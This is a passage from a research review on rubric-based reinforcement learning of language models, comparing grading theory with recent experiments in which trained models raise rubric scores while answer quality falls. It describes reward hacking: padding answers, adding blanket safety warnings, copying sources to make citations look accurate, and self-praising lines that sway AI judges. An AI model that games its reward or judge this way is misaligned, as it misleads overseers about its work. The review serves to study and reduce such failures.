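When the tasks compete, the teacher works ten hours instead of eight and doubles the time spent on drill. All the school's figures improve, but the pupils are worse off. When the tasks help each other, the same bonus, tied to the same incomplete test, also increases the time spent on writing.

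Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a builder who can move attention freely between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities the homeowner can't measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail. They assume the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the builder's attention away from those qualities, so the best contract is a fixed wage. They suggest this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

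A language model does not tire or enjoy its work, so the cost function has no literal counterpart in training. Qualities can still compete for space, since every added fact lengthens the answer or displaces something else. They can also compete because GRPO makes a high-scoring answer more probable as a whole, including any faults the rubric doesn't cover. Unlisted qualities therefore suffer if, among the answers the model currently writes, those that meet more criteria are worse in other ways.

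The link between checkable properties and the rest of quality can change during training. At first, an answer that omits the dose is probably careless in other ways too, so rewarding answers that include it also improves the rest. Once most answers include the main facts, the model may gain the remaining points mainly by packing in more facts. The fiction results would fit such a change, since overall quality rose at first.

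Employers in the multitask model can remedy the problem by weakening the bonus, monitoring quality alongside output, or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Developers can approximate the first two remedies by stopping training early or adding another source of reward. Dividing the work is harder because a single answer has to both contain the right facts and present them well.

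### Analytic and holistic marking

Teachers faced the same problem with student essays. According to *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009), universities mostly graded holistically until the mid-1990s, with markers forming an impression of the whole work and turning it directly into a grade. Many universities have since moved to analytic grading, where the marker judges each preset criterion separately and combines the judgments using a rule, often a weighted sum. They wanted to make grades less arbitrary and show students the reasons for them.

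There is some evidence that rubrics make marking more consistent. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, concluded that rubrics can lead markers to interpret a student's performance in fairly similar ways. They also called for more rigorous studies and more attention to validity, which is whether a grade reflects the quality it stands for. A guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), drawing on a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, describes analytic rubrics as often more accurate for individual students, and holistic ones as easier and cheaper for large-scale assessments of a population. On that view, analytic rubrics suit training better, because GRPO compares individual answers.

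Sadler notes that markers often agree on a grade while disagreeing substantially about the separate criteria, partly because many different combinations of scores add up to a middling total. With six yes/no criteria, 20 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts add up to three, but only one adds up to six. Two markers can therefore both give a total of three without ticking any of the same boxes.

Sadler's main objection is to the validity of analytic grades. Published lists of criteria for essays usually contain between 6 and 12 items, but when Sadler pooled such lists he had more than 50, and he did not consider even those complete. Any usable rubric therefore includes only some of the possible criteria, and some essays will have important features that it omits. A longer list would not fully solve this because, according to Sadler, experts learn to recognise some qualities through experience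 and cannot put them into words as criteria.

Under Sadler's strict test, a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that does not excel on one or more criteria, or a work that is strong on every criterion but not good. For training, mediocre answers with high scores are the more serious problem, because an algorithm that maximises the rubric score will find them if the model can produce them.

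Sadler's evidence comes largely from conversations with academics about their own marking. They recognised both kinds of failure: brilliant work that did not score highly on every criterion, and work that met each criterion well but seemed mediocre. He claims that such cases occur but does not estimate how often. He also describes serious faults in holistic marking, including bias and the tendency to mark an average essay down after a run of excellent ones.

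The academics commonly handled these conflicts by adjusting the scores on the criteria until the total matched their overall impression. Some grades that appear to come from an analytic rubric are therefore partly holistic. A judge model that assesses each criterion separately doesn't make this correction, so a good record for rubrics among human markers may overstate how well the same criteria would work in training.

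Later reviews are more favourable to rubrics. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) found that empirical support for their benefits had grown steadily, although criticism had grown too. The Chartered College of Teaching's summary of that review, *Revitalising rubrics*, reports studies in which students used rubrics to understand what teachers expected, regulate their own learning and improve their work. This looks like the case where the measured and unmeasured tasks help each other. But students, like the teacher who works without a bonus, usually have reasons of their own to write well. A language model starts with good habits from its earlier training, and further training can erode them.

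### Predictions from simple sums

Well-known research in psychology counters the claim that expert impressions are better than lists. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Both predicted numerical outcomes, such as professors' ratings of new PhDs, from numerical factors, such as the students' earlier test scores. Formulas with optimal weights outperformed expert intuition. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, presented evidence that formulas without optimal weights also outperform it. Even giving every factor the same weight worked well.

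One of his examples compared how often a couple had sex with how often they argued. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that all 12 unhappy couples in one set of data argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse. Subtracting one number from the other therefore sorted 40 of 42 couples correctly, although it left out nearly everything a counsellor would want to know about a marriage.

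By analogy, a sum of rubric verdicts could beat an expert's overall impression even if the list is incomplete and the weights are crude. The analogy is plausible for comparing existing answers, but Sadler doubts it even there, noting that formulas beat experts in some settings and lose to them in others. Researchers can also check a prediction against a later outcome or an independent measurement, whereas essay quality has no measure independent of someone's judgement.

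Training also differs because it optimises the score, whereas the couples were not trying to improve theirs. Sex and arguments were good indicators of happiness presumably because both reflected the state of the relationship. If a counsellor paid couples for having more sex than arguments, some would avoid difficult subjects. Their scores would rise while their marriages stayed the same or got worse, and the formula would no longer separate happy couples from unhappy ones.

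Harford mentions a milder version of this problem. He advises asking couples about the quality of their relationship before asking them to count how often they have sex and fight, because counting can provoke a crisis. One woman decided to file for divorce after doing the count.

Dawes's result gives some reason to trust a simple sum on the answers a model writes before rubric training, but much less reason to trust it several hundred steps later, because by then the model has learned to write answers that score well.

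### Criteria that a judge can check

The multitask model takes the measured tasks as given, but in rubric training someone has to choose what to measure, and developers' published requirements favour criteria that a judge can check easily.

Gunjal and colleagues wanted each criterion to be self-contained, so that a person or a model could assess it without outside context or specialist knowledge. They also wanted rubrics to cover style, coherence, completeness and safety as well as facts. These two aims can conflict. For example, to tell whether an answer gives the most space to the most urgent advice, a judge must know which advice is most urgent. The criterion can name that advice, but then its writer has to anticipate what a good answer will contain.

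They also tested using the same general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information. This did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt, and they attribute the gap to general criteria missing requirements and common errors. The result is a good reason to write specific criteria, but it may also lead developers to drop concision and similar qualities, which are easier to state in general terms.

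Chen and colleagues' survey defines a rubric's criteria as mutually independent units that evaluators can check separately and reproducibly. Read strictly, this definition leaves little room for qualities that depend on how the parts of an answer relate to each other. However, the survey also covers rubrics that rate quality on graded scales and rubrics for users' unstated expectations, so the field does not limit itself to simple facts.

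In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues wanted checklist items to be objective (easy to verify) and atomic (limited to one aspect of quality). Their reason was that vague criteria are more likely to reward bad answers, which earlier research had found often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward good ones. Requiring objective items protects against one form of reward hacking, but may remove hard-to-check qualities before training begins.

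The researchers also used objectivity and atomicity to compare checklists written directly from the instruction with checklists written after reading attempts to follow it. They rated checklists for 50 instructions by hand, and GPT-4o rated checklists for all 500 in the benchmark.

| Quality of the checklist | By hand: from instruction | By hand: from attempts | GPT-4o: from instruction | GPT-4o: from attempts |
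|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Viswanathan and colleagues chose the checklists written from attempts, which did better on objectivity, atomicity and overall preference in both evaluations. They describe the trends in the two evaluations as consistent, but the results for comprehensiveness conflict. The chosen checklists covered more of what matters in an answer when rated by hand, but less when rated by GPT-4o. The hand ratings came from a small sample of the benchmark's easier instructions, and GPT-4o may overlook qualities that are hard to put into words, so it is unclear whether the choice reduced coverage.

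The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of requiring objective and atomic items, because the two methods differ in what the model reads before it writes. To measure that effect directly, researchers could collect the reasons experts give for preferring one answer to another and turn all of them into criteria. They would record which criteria the requirement removes, and train one model on the full list and another on the reduced one. Experts who had not seen either list could then compare the two models' answers.

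## The view that the written criteria cause the tilt

If a rubric lists what an answer should contain but little of what it should avoid, a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this explains much of the tilt. The group, which includes Gunjal, works at Scale AI, where *Rubrics as Rewards* originated.

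Part of their study deals with judges that give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet. To see what happens when such errors are rarer, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts from RubricHub, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On sample answers, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three leading models on 92% of criteria.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

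The researchers compared the model's answers to 500 prompts before and after training. Three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged each pair of answers with and without the prompt's rubric.

On 432 prompts, the panel produced a majority winner both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 of them (86%). Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%). The paper's text gives these percentages as 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't quite match its table of counts, perhaps because it treats ties differently. On 304 prompts, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

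The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judge models rated the trained model lower overall, by 0.74 to 1.39 points. The same judges produced both sets of verdicts, so a general preference for one style of answer can't explain the reversal, though their ratings could still be unreliable.

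The tilt was much smaller in science. A model trained on RubricHub's science prompts with the same judge lost about 0.3 points overall and won 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. Training with a weaker judge made the decline larger in both fields.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical model on HealthBench. During training, its score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but its overall rating from judges without a rubric fell by 0.24. Those judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts where both panels reached a decision. A large gain on HealthBench can therefore accompany a small loss in overall quality as these judges see it, so a higher HealthBench score is weaker evidence that rubric training makes answers better.

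### Merits on the list, faults off it

To explain the reversal, the researchers had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts into presence and absence criteria. For each kind, the table shows its share of the total weight and how often the model's answers met those criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
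| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| Gives a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
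| Avoids a specified fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group.

With these weights, neglecting the absence criteria could lower the model's reward only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 100, its progress on presence criteria added about 13.4 points, and its decline on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2. If it had gone on to fail every absence criterion, it would have lost about 4.4 points and still scored about nine points higher than at the start.

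Safety warnings improved most, contributing nearly 3 points to the reward, over a fifth of the total gain. But judges without a rubric rated safety slightly lower than before. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question, so a model can learn to add it everywhere. Specific facts are harder to supply because the model has to know them.

Rubrics contain few absence criteria because, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, a writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer needs, but not all the ways it could mislead, go off topic or claim too much. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another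 adds that the calcium carbonate it produces is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks. Few people would think to write a criterion against discussing the solubility of calcium carbonate until they had seen an answer do it.

The way developers generate rubrics probably adds to the imbalance. They often have a model draft the criteria using a good answer as a reference, which has many merits and few faults.

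A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many faults in one line, but the judge must check every claim in the answer to apply it. With a yes/no verdict, an answer with one error also scores the same as an answer with ten. If all sixteen answers in a GRPO group contain an error, the criterion has no effect on training.

HealthBench's criteria are less one-sided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with the milder effects they found there. But they used the same model for both tests, and it was trained on RubricHub's criteria. The balance of HealthBench's rubrics could therefore affect only the verdicts of judges who saw them. The smaller decline in ratings from judges who didn't see the rubrics must have another cause, such as the kinds of question HealthBench contains.

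### More claims, more false claims

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The number of factual claims rose, and so did the number of false ones.

To test whether presence criteria were linked to this growth, the researchers followed the same prompts across eight checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training). They subtracted each prompt's average over all checkpoints so that difficult prompts, which have low scores and many errors throughout, would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria than usual for their prompt tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). For absence criteria, the correlations with length and total claims were close to zero.

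These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts but not changes over the course of training. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Absence scores hardly changed, so a shared trend could produce little correlation between them and length.

The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with presence scores (−0.01). This suggests that answers contained more errors because they made more claims, rather than because each claim had become less reliable. This matters for the ratings above because the judges' instructions tie the factual correctness score to the number of false claims, so a long answer will usually score lower than a short one with the same error rate.

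Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say that it doesn't establish a single cause. They had the resources for only one training run per setting, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. Their design is also limited on the question of format against content, because they varied the judge but kept the criteria and the additive formula the same. The results would look much the same if adding up the verdicts were the real problem. A direct test of the criteria has to change them and measure whether the tilt shrinks.

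### Criteria written during training

One way to find unanticipated faults is to wait for them to appear in the model's answers. Rezaei and colleagues mention an example from earlier work, in which models trained with rubrics began to praise their own answers with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant". This praise often convinced the judge that the advice was relevant.

The OnlineRubrics method adds criteria at every training step. It pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from a comparison model, which can be the original model or the version from the previous step. Another language model, o3-mini, lists differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric and scores the answers on the longer list.

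Rezaei and colleagues support the approach with a short derivation. Suppose that the true quality of an answer $o$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of verdicts on listed criteria ($E$) and unlisted ones ($I$):

$$U(x,o)=w_E^\top f_E(x,o)+w_I^\top f_I(x,o)$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_I$ are lists of verdicts, each 0 or 1, and $w_E$ and $w_I$ are their weights. The training reward contains only the first term. Let $g_U$ be the average change that training would make to the model's parameters with the true reward, and $g_R$ the change it makes with the incomplete one. The part of the reward that is missing can never be larger than the sum of the absolute unlisted weights, $\|w_I\|_1$. It follows that

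$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where the square root measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to its parameters. Moving a genuine criterion from the unlisted to the listed group, with the right weight, lowers the limit on how far training can go wrong.

The result is only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may not shrink when the limit does. The derivation also assumes that quality is a weighted sum of yes/no properties. Anyone who agrees with Sadler that some qualities can't be put into words as criteria will reject that assumption, as will critics of additive scoring.

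In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OnlineRubrics did up to 8% better than training on fixed, human-written rubrics. The tests included GPQA-Diamond, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and held-out prompts with their own rubrics. The judges in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't use the training criteria, so the gains aren't limited to the rubric score. But the gains don't measure tilt, because an AI judge that favours long answers would reward some of the same padding. The main themes of the new criteria were transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning, which sound more like further merits than faults to avoid.

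In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) explicitly ask for criteria that describe faults. While training their research-report model, they have GPT-4.1 read a group of the model's answers and write positive and negative criteria. The positive criteria describe strengths or useful findings that the rubric doesn't yet reward. The negative criteria describe bad habits that appear across the answers, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look more accurate.

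Reinforcement learning with these evolving rubrics raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. All four grade answers with rubrics that people wrote or checked, although two also report measures such as relevance and citation accuracy. The gain is large, but such an average could miss a tilt, as HealthBench did for Mahmoud and colleagues.

Both methods have trouble correcting a fault once every answer has it, so criteria written during training need to be added before then. DR Tulu's training drops criteria that don't distinguish between the answers in a group, so it would discard a rule against copying if every answer copied. OnlineRubrics can still detect the fault by comparing the answers with those of the original model, but the new criterion has no effect until at least one answer in the group avoids the fault.

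### Repairs before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the loopholes in a rubric before training starts. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method has a language model write an answer that meets every current criterion but contains a serious defect. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria remain intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if several pass without an accepted change.

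The repaired rubrics ranked existing answers better than rubrics that the same model wrote directly from the prompt. Across nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, the repaired rubrics picked the better one 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the others. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The number of criteria hardly grew (on one benchmark, from 4.4 to 4.7 per prompt), so the improvement came from better criteria, not longer lists.

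Yang and colleagues then trained three Qwen models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 everyday requests. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are typical in one respect, because adjusting for length reduces the gain considerably:

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
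| Written directly from the prompt | 32.9% | 30.2% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| Refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Repaired by RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

RubricArmor and the method of Zhang and colleagues have similar raw scores, but RubricArmor scores higher when the benchmarks adjust for length or style. Yang and colleagues reasonably call this indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. The adjusted scores make it unlikely that RubricArmor's advantage comes from longer answers or heavier formatting, but they don't show whether factual correctness or relevance suffered.

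The row for unrepaired rubrics shows that training on them did not make the model worse by these measures, although the same starting model declined clearly in the medical experiments. So a rubric that omits faults doesn't always produce a visible tilt, and RubricArmor had no severe decline to repair in this test. This test and the medical experiments differ in subject, number of prompts and probably length of rubric, any of which could explain the different results.

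People can also write better criteria from the start. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe the rules that experts at the data company Surge AI follow. Before writing a criterion, the experts read several answers to the prompt and restate what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

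Another rule, from Mehta and colleagues, is that each criterion should test the smallest unit that is still meaningful. They found that literally following the usual advice, that each criterion should test one thing, can give partial credit to confidently wrong answers. In this report's terms, this rule is about format, while the rule about intent is about content. The experts also edit a reference answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict does too.

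Training on 1,000 prompts with rubrics of this kind raised the share of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model met on held-out prompts by 15.5 percentage points. The model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two outside instruction-following benchmarks that grade answers with rubrics too. These results are good evidence that the training carries over to new prompts and to other people's criteria. But they only compare the model before and after training, so they don't show how much the rule about intent contributed, or whether qualities outside the rubrics suffered.

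### Changed criteria and the medical tilt

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested three follow-up experiments: changing the weights of different kinds of criteria, adding criteria against particular faults, and updating rubrics during training. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried versions of all three with the same starting model and medical data but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubric.

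| Training reward | Win rate against untrained model | Overall rating (1–7) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 4.94 | 2,432 |
| Original rubric | 3.1% | 3.29 | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | – | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 3.79 | 8,457 |
| Criteria added by OnlineRubrics | 10.6% | 3.95 | 8,736 |

The run on the original rubric went even worse than the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, though the different judge may explain some of the gap. In one printed example, the model answers a question about allergies and coughing, signs off as "Qwen", and then repeats the cycle several times with new versions of the same answer. In science, the model trained on the original rubric won 38.6% of comparisons here and 37.6% in the earlier study, so the tilt is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

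Changing the criteria barely improved win rates, but it recovered part of the loss in ratings. Training on the original rubric lowered the overall rating by 1.65 points. Adding two general criteria recovered about 30% of that loss, and OnlineRubrics recovered about 40%. The answers improved, but seldom enough to beat the untrained model's.

Training also did not make the model better at avoiding listed faults. The untrained model met 40.4% of the absence criteria. This fell to 37.2% after training on the original rubric, 36.9% with OnlineRubrics, and 34.0% with the two general criteria.

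The general criteria failed even though they describe the problem exactly. One requires every part of the answer to be necessary, with no padding or repetition, and the other requires every claim to be correct. In a list of about 26 criteria, the average length in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample, two more count for little unless the developer weights them much more heavily than the rest. They are also all-or-nothing, so an answer with three unnecessary sentences fails the first criterion just as an answer with thirty does, and removing most of the padding earns no reward.

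Ryu and colleagues therefore tested the same two demands in another form. They split an answer into units of about one sentence and had the judge decide whether each was necessary and whether it was correct. The share of units that pass both tests is the answer's precision, $P$. They combined this with the usual rubric score, which they call recall, $R$, using the harmonic mean:

$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

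As an invented example, suppose an answer has ten sentences, five of them both necessary and correct, and meets 40% of the rubric by weight. Its combined reward is 0.44. The model then adds five sentences, one of which is necessary and correct and raises the rubric score to 45%. The ordinary reward would rise from 0.40 to 0.45, but the combined reward falls to 0.42 because only six of the fifteen sentences are now necessary and correct.

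A model trained in this way won 44.0% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 4.3% when the same two demands were added to the list as items. More specific criteria also did worse than 44.0%. The win rate was 20.7% when a language model wrote precision criteria for each prompt by comparing answers from the untrained model and the rubric-trained one, and 14.3% when it wrote new criteria at every training step. If the tilt came mainly from having too few faults on the list, these detailed lists should have done better than two general demands.

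The best version of the method, which Ryu and colleagues call FORK, also changes how the judge decides what is necessary. Each criterion that the answer meets earns one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter. Sentences whose total credit falls below a threshold count as unnecessary. FORK raised the win rate to 68.0% and the overall rating to 5.20, above the untrained model's 4.94. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters. A variant that gives slightly more weight to recall met 42.9% of the absence criteria, more than the model met before training.

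This definition of necessity penalises merits that the rubric doesn't list. If no criterion covers reassurance, a sentence that reassures a frightened patient lowers the precision score, whereas under an ordinary rubric it would only go unrewarded. GPT-5.4 still preferred FORK's answers, but the judging instructions, which Ryu and colleagues took from the earlier study, stress the correctness and conciseness that FORK trains for. With another team's instructions, the win rate was even higher, at 84.8%.

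These results support Mahmoud and colleagues on one point, that ordinary rubric rewards barely penalise unnecessary or false material and that a reward that does penalise it can remove most of the medical tilt. But they count against the idea that developers can solve the problem simply by listing more faults in the rubric. *Eat Your Precision* got its largest improvement by changing how the judge checks the answer and how the formula combines the results, without rewording the original criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) goes further and argues that the medical criteria are not to blame, because grouping the same sentences differently recovers a third of the loss.

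## The view that adding up separate scores causes the tilt

Under additive scoring, an answer can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. If telling a patient to call an ambulance is worth five points, an answer that leaves this out can recover the points with a definition of the illness and a reminder to drink water. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as the main reason that rubric training damages medical answers. A weighted sum counts the decision to send someone to hospital as one item among thirty, which is not how doctors treat it.

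The argument depends on how hard the criteria are to meet. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so with equal weights, raising any of them by one percentage point adds the same amount. Judging whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, whereas almost any model can already add a line about hydration, so adding that line is the easier way to raise the score. The researchers call this an argument about what the reward favours, not a proof that training will produce that behaviour.

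### Rewards for edited answers

The researchers tested part of the argument without training a model. They took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what rubric-trained models do, and recorded how the edits changed the reward, which is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Edit to the answer | Additive | Grouped, same wording | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
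| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing moved each reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under additive scoring, merely mentioning an item raised the reward by 7.3 points, deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless test did not lower it. If these effects add up, an answer could drop its most important recommendation, mention one more item and score about six points higher.

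Grouped scoring, where a group of criteria counts only if all of them hold, removed the reward for the bare mention. But deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so grouping gave the model little more reason to get the decision right. The drop was probably small because many answers already failed another criterion in the same group, so the group scored zero with or without the advice.

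Under whole-checklist scoring, the needless test lowered the score by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbids it. The judge apparently applied a standard that isn't on the checklist when it rated the answer as a whole. Whole-checklist scoring therefore changes more than how the scores are added up, so grouping with the original wording is the cleaner test of format.

### The same criteria under three kinds of scoring

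The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GRPO, three times under each reward, using identically worded criteria. For the grouped version, a language model sorted each prompt's criteria, usually 20 to 30, into two to five groups. For the whole-checklist version, the judge gave ratings from 1 to 10.

They measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the share of a conversation's own weighted criteria that an answer meets. Appropriateness is the score on 34 general criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, scored both. On a standard measure of agreement with individual physicians' labels, it reached 0.62 on the 34 criteria, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

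| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

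Additive training raised coverage by 5.5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, to less than half its starting value. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", an additively trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the decline in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

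Grouping the same sentences recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points, or 32%, and whole-checklist scoring recovered 10.7, or 38%. Coverage was slightly higher than under additive scoring, so the models did not improve by covering less of the rubric. The three grouped runs scored between 31.9 and 38.8, and the three additive runs between 24.3 and 28.4, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the difference.

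GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, gave all the models much lower scores, but the two methods still recovered about 40% of the loss by its scores. With the larger Qwen3-8B, grouping recovered roughly a third of the loss and whole-checklist scoring a little over half.

These controls are good evidence that additive scoring causes part of the medical tilt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* goes further and claims that the medical criteria "are not to blame", which the controls do not support. At 4 billion parameters, more than 60% of the loss remains under either alternative, and appropriateness stays 17 to 19 points below the untrained model's. That remaining loss could come from the criteria or the judge. In the grouped runs, some of it could also come from addition, because the reward is still a sum over groups.

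In an earlier version of their paper, before the one with the 31% gain, Gunjal and colleagues compared the two main scoring methods using the same criteria and judge. On HealthBench, models trained with whole-checklist scoring reached 31.9% and those trained with additive scoring 29.8% when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, compared with 31.1% and 25.6% when o3-mini wrote them. On GPQA-Diamond, additive scoring did 5 to 6 points worse than whole-checklist scoring and no better than a plain rating without a rubric, although repeated tests of the same model varied by 2 to 5 points.

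Gunjal and colleagues concluded that a judge balances criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights do. Their results suggest that additive scoring is not the best way to raise a rubric score. They did not measure whether additive scoring harmed qualities outside the rubric.

### Shorter answers, new weights and a KL penalty

The additively trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious possible explanation. Halving the maximum length during training made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, so moderate shortening does not solve the problem. Shortening the answers further might still help, since they remained more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Ryu and colleagues' FORK, which did beat its untrained starting point, shortened answers much more.

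Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate items from the score, and gave requests for needless tests a negative weight. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the list, and if all weights had been equal at the start, these changes would have raised their share of the positive weight to about 38%. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than before.

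The tilt remained when important criteria were worth more points, but combining the judge's verdicts differently reduced it. The critical criteria were still harder to meet, and an answer could earn the other 62% of the points without meeting them. Weights are part of a rubric's format, so this result narrows the claim about format.

The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which penalises departures from the starting model. Weak penalties reduced coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. The strongest raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. The penalty mostly worked by keeping the model close to where it began, although the researchers' description of this as recovery by stopping learning is slightly too strong, since about a third of the coverage gain remained.

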